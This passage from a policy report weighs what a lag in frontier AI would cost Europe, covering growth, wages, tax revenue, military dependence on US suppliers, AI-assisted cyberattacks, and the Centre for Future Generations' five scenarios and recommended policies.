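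For ordinary users, the time it takes to adopt AI may matter more than the lag in models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest, and that the difference is growing. Europe 2031's *Summary* (2026) claims that data-protection rules keep most European civil servants from using frontier systems. A ministry that takes two years to approve any AI tool would gain little if Europe's lag fell from nine months to three.

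The speed at which developers have copied frontier models in the past suggests that Europe could stay within about a year of the frontier if it had enough compute. But models now improve much more in a year than they used to, and the gap will matter most to people whose opponents or competitors have the better model.

### Growth, wages and profits

Economists disagree widely about how much growth AI will bring. Negele and colleagues cite Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI will add only 1.1 to 1.6 per cent to GDP over ten years. Acemoglu counted the tasks AI could do cheaply and found they make up a small part of the economy. Other forecasters expect growth of well over 10 per cent a year, because the supply of workers would no longer limit output if AI could do all human work. A company could then expand by buying more chips, and the extra output would pay for even more.

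How much AI raises growth matters much more than how long Europe is delayed. If the gains in Acemoglu's estimate arrive evenly and Europe gets them a year late, the EU's annual output will be €20–29 billion lower than without the delay. That is less than the €27–42 billion annual cost of a 5 GW data centre. If AI instead makes economies grow by 10 per cent a year, a region on the same path but a year behind will have an economy about 9 per cent smaller. For today's EU, that would be about €1.6 trillion a year. The data centre would then clearly be worth paying for if it removed the delay, though it might not.

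Acemoglu published his estimate before AI could do research mathematics or write most of a company's code, and it now looks low. Growth of 10 per cent a year is still a forecast, and no large rich economy has come close to sustaining that rate. Hospitals need permits, factories need machines, and people may not want a robot to look after their parents, so growth could be slow even with very capable AI.

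When AI replaces cognitive work, its price sets a ceiling on wages for the same work. If an AI can do a year of bookkeeping for €5,000, few employers will pay a person €40,000 to do it. Workers could still benefit overall if there were still plenty of tasks only people could do, because a richer society would pay more for those. In the model in Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), wages can keep rising if there are always harder tasks left for people, but collapse if machines can eventually do everything.

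If wages collapse, most income goes to the owners of chips, models, land and anything else that stays scarce. That is a problem for every country, but especially for one that owns few chips and models. Negele and colleagues describe a world of "AGI-makers and AGI-takers", in which the makers can control access to AGI and so influence how fast other economies grow.

Europeans could reduce this risk by owning shares in American AI companies. Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares, so Norwegians will receive some of the profits wherever they arise. No EU country has a fund of that size, and most of their pension systems invest little. Shares would bring in dividends, but they wouldn't guarantee access to the models. Buyers who wait until an AI boom is certain will also pay a high price.

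### What happens to tax revenue

Governments could lose revenue even while the economy grows, because European countries tax work more heavily than profits. For example, a call centre might employ 100 people at a cost of €40,000 each, or €4 million a year. If income tax and social contributions take 40 per cent, the government collects €1.6 million. The company then replaces its staff with American voice agents that cost €1 million a year. If it keeps the €3 million saving as profit, taxed at 21 per cent, the government collects €0.63 million. The government loses almost €1 million a year and may have to support 100 unemployed people. The American supplier pays most of the tax on its own profit elsewhere.

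The result is less bleak if the workers find other jobs. If competition forces the company to pass the saving on to its customers, the extra profit disappears, but the customers have €3 million more to spend, and some of that will pay wages in Europe. Revenue from value-added tax also falls less than revenue from profit tax when suppliers are foreign, because governments collect value-added tax where the customers are.

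*AI Preparedness*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), recommends that governments plan for this loss of revenue while labour markets are still stable. It warns that none of the obvious remedies is easy. Higher profit taxes may drive companies away. A tax on AI would discourage European firms from using it and could provoke a dispute with Washington. Forcing employers to keep human staff would protect revenue at first, but they could then lose business to foreign rivals that use AI freely. A European frontier developer would keep more of the profit taxable in Europe, but governments would still lose the tax on wages.

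### How far European forces rely on foreign AI

In 2025 NATO bought the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir to help commanders combine intelligence and select targets. The same year, Germany's military computing company, BWI, chose Google to provide a cloud service that runs in BWI's own data centres, cut off from the internet. The separation makes it hard for anyone abroad to switch the service off, but new versions still have to come from Google. There seems to be no public estimate of how much of European forces' AI is foreign.

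In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week after a quarrel between the two countries' presidents. Many European armies rely on the same American satellites and analysts, so in a similar dispute, losing American AI would probably be only part of their problem.

Europe has its own suppliers of military AI. Helsing, a Munich company, makes attack drones and software for fighter aircraft, and its software flew a Swedish Gripen in test flights in 2025. The French armed forces have an agreement to run Mistral's models on French infrastructure. Europe's lag in language models hardly matters for drones, because the software inside them has to run on a small chip, often without a radio link, and so cannot be a frontier model. The lag matters more for analysing intelligence, planning operations and designing new weapons, where commanders and engineers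 can use a large data centre.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a government can fear even a domestic supplier's influence over an AI model. Anthropic wanted assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

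The Pentagon can threaten an American supplier with the loss of government business, and Congress can pass laws to control it. A European defence ministry has much less power over the same company and has to worry about both the supplier's own rules and orders from Washington. Some of the Pentagon's concern may have been a negotiating tactic, and in August a court in California found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But if the argument about influence is even partly right, European forces shouldn't depend on a closed foreign model for anything they couldn't do without it.

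### What a large AI lead could change in war

Advanced AI could help an army analyse information and make decisions faster. Negele and colleagues describe how it could also coordinate huge numbers of cheap drones, making quantity matter more than quality, or fill a battlefield with decoys so that the enemy could not tell which targets were real. Better planning of logistics, training and production would let a country field more forces for the same money.

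Some writers expect a decisive military advantage, because automated research could invent new weapons faster than an enemy could adapt. They compare it to the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with better technology overwhelmed Iraq's army, then the fourth largest in the world, within weeks. Critics reply that Iraq's forces were also badly trained and led, and that the country was isolated. Negele and colleagues note that weapons that suddenly change the balance of power are rare in history. A country with a brilliant design still has to build the weapon in large numbers and teach soldiers to use it.

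Europe's most likely opponent in a war is Russia, which has no frontier developer, so a Europe nine months behind the American frontier could still have better AI than its opponent. But Russia can download Chinese open-weight models, and China might give it more help. Europe would be in the most danger if the United States cut off access to its AI during a war while China kept supplying Russia. The war in Ukraine suggests that a lag of months could then be damaging, because both sides there change their drones and jamming equipment within weeks.

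Nuclear weapons would still make an invasion of France or Britain extremely dangerous. Together the two countries have roughly 500 warheads, and each normally keeps at least one armed submarine hidden at sea. To avoid nuclear retaliation, an attacker would have to find and destroy these submarines before they could fire. Better AI might make them easier to find, but it would also help the defenders hide them, and seawater would still limit detection. AI could make nuclear forces harder to destroy but also leave leaders less time to decide, and experts disagree about whether the overall effect would be stabilising.

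Nuclear deterrence offers little protection against smaller attacks. No government would launch a nuclear missile because hackers had shut down a port or drones had crossed its border. Britain also takes its missiles from a stock it shares with the United States, so its deterrent is not fully independent.

Falling behind in AI would be less dangerous for Europe as long as NATO held. If the United States had the best military AI and was willing to defend Europe, Europe would benefit from the American lead without owning the technology. But it would also become more dependent on American protection, when many European governments want to rely on that protection less.

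### Cyberattacks and late access to the best models

Cyberattacks by people using AI agents rose sharply in the autumn of 2026. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, Nippon.com reported in *Double Trouble*. That is about eight times the spring's daily rate. Investigators think many of the attacks involved AI. On 5 December the FBI warned that such campaigns were targeting critical infrastructure worldwide, according to Newsweek.

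Most of these attackers did not have the best models. The British agency said they used cheap open models or illegally resold access, and that their methods were faster and more persistent than before but not new. It thought good security practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks it had seen. Against the current attacks, therefore, European organisations would gain more from installing updates promptly and checking who can log in than from getting a frontier model a few months earlier.

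Early access matters more when a new model can find unknown flaws. Suppose a closed model can find a serious flaw in a hospital's software, and open-weight models can do the same three months later. A defender who gets the closed model on its first day has three months to find and fix the flaw before criminals have an equally good tool. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Mythos about five months after Anthropic announced it. A defender who waited that long would start looking for the flaw two months after criminals could.

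European users still benefit when American companies get early access. If Microsoft finds a flaw in Windows, it sends the fix to customers everywhere. Late access does the most harm to software that few people outside Europe use, such as a national health service's records system or the controls of a local power grid. No large American company has a strong reason to check those systems first.

Defenders are also slower because they have to follow procurement and data-protection rules, which criminals can ignore. CFG recommends faster approval for defensive AI, and suggests that large EU countries share their tools with small ones because their networks are connected. It would match European control to the risk, with full control for the most sensitive systems and ordinary commercial models for routine ones. It also warns that attackers could target an AI defence system, since taking it over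 would give them access to everything it protects.

A government that replaced American security tools with weaker European ones could therefore make its networks less safe. It would do better to keep a European or open-weight substitute in reserve and have its staff practise with it.

### Five possible futures

The Centre for Future Generations worked with outside experts to develop five scenarios for AI's future, which differ in how fast AI improves and how few developers control the best systems. The table shows what a lag could mean for Europe in each.

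| Scenario | How AI develops | What a lag could cost Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Progress slows and open-weight models spread | Little, because Europe narrows the gap, though criminals can use open models too |
| Big AI | Progress continues at the present pace and a few companies dominate | High prices, profits abroad and the risk that suppliers restrict access |
| Arms Race | The United States and China compete and tighten export controls | Pressure to join one side, and weaker defences if it loses access |
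| Diplomacy | A serious accident or evidence of danger leads to international limits | Less in a pause, if Europe has the experts to help enforce it |
| Takeoff | AI automates its own research and improves very fast | The most, because even a short lag covers many generations of models |

CFG did not assign probabilities to these scenarios. In its original text, the Plateau scenario began with models still making mistakes in basic reasoning in 2026 while American investment stalled. Neither happened, although progress could still slow later. The other four scenarios can follow one another. For example, an arms race could lead to an accident and then to diplomacy, so a government cannot just prepare for the most likely one.

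CFG therefore looked for policies that would be useful whatever happened. Its evaluators started with more than 40 and rated each for urgency, political feasibility, difficulty and performance in the five scenarios. They kept 20, which CFG considers sound in all five.

| Aim | Most urgent | Other options |
|---|---|---|
| Build | A single EU capital market; AI experts in government at close to industry pay; zones with fast permits for data centres | Research agencies modelled on ARPA; common rules for using AI across the EU; tax systems that can cope with the loss of jobs |
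| Defend | AI defences for critical infrastructure; research to make models harder to misuse | High-security data centres; stronger leverage in semiconductors; less dependence on others for energy, materials and security; public skills and tools against manipulation; industries that AI companies need as partners |
| Lead | Basic research on AI safety | Clearer digital rules; the EU's code of practice as a global standard; partnerships with countries such as the UK and Japan; a CERN for AI; technology to verify agreements; joint projects on problems such as climate and health |

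Options that are sound in all five scenarios are still more useful in some than in others. According to CFG's notes, five of the six most urgent options are at least valuable in every scenario. The sixth, making models harder to misuse, is less urgent in Big AI, where companies already restrict open-weight models. Some of the others vary more in usefulness. Becoming an essential industrial partner would help most in Big AI, but CFG thinks it could matter less in Takeoff, where rapid automation might bypass Europe's factories. Technology for verifying agreements would be essential in Arms Race and Diplomacy, but few governments would ask for it in Plateau.

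CFG's own evaluators made these ratings, so they are a useful starting point but weak evidence that a policy would work. CFG rates a single capital market, tax reform and reduced dependence on foreign energy and materials as both very difficult and politically unlikely, but these may be the options Europe needs most.

CFG warns governments against choosing only the options they like, because many depend on one another. A CERN for AI would need data centres, for example, and threats over semiconductors would have little effect if the other side could cut off Europe's energy. But the EU is unlikely to carry out all 20 options at once, given how few of Draghi's recommendations it had completed after a year. Hiring AI experts, funding safety research and improving cyber defences can start without a new European capital market, and they would be worth paying for even if AGI never arrived.
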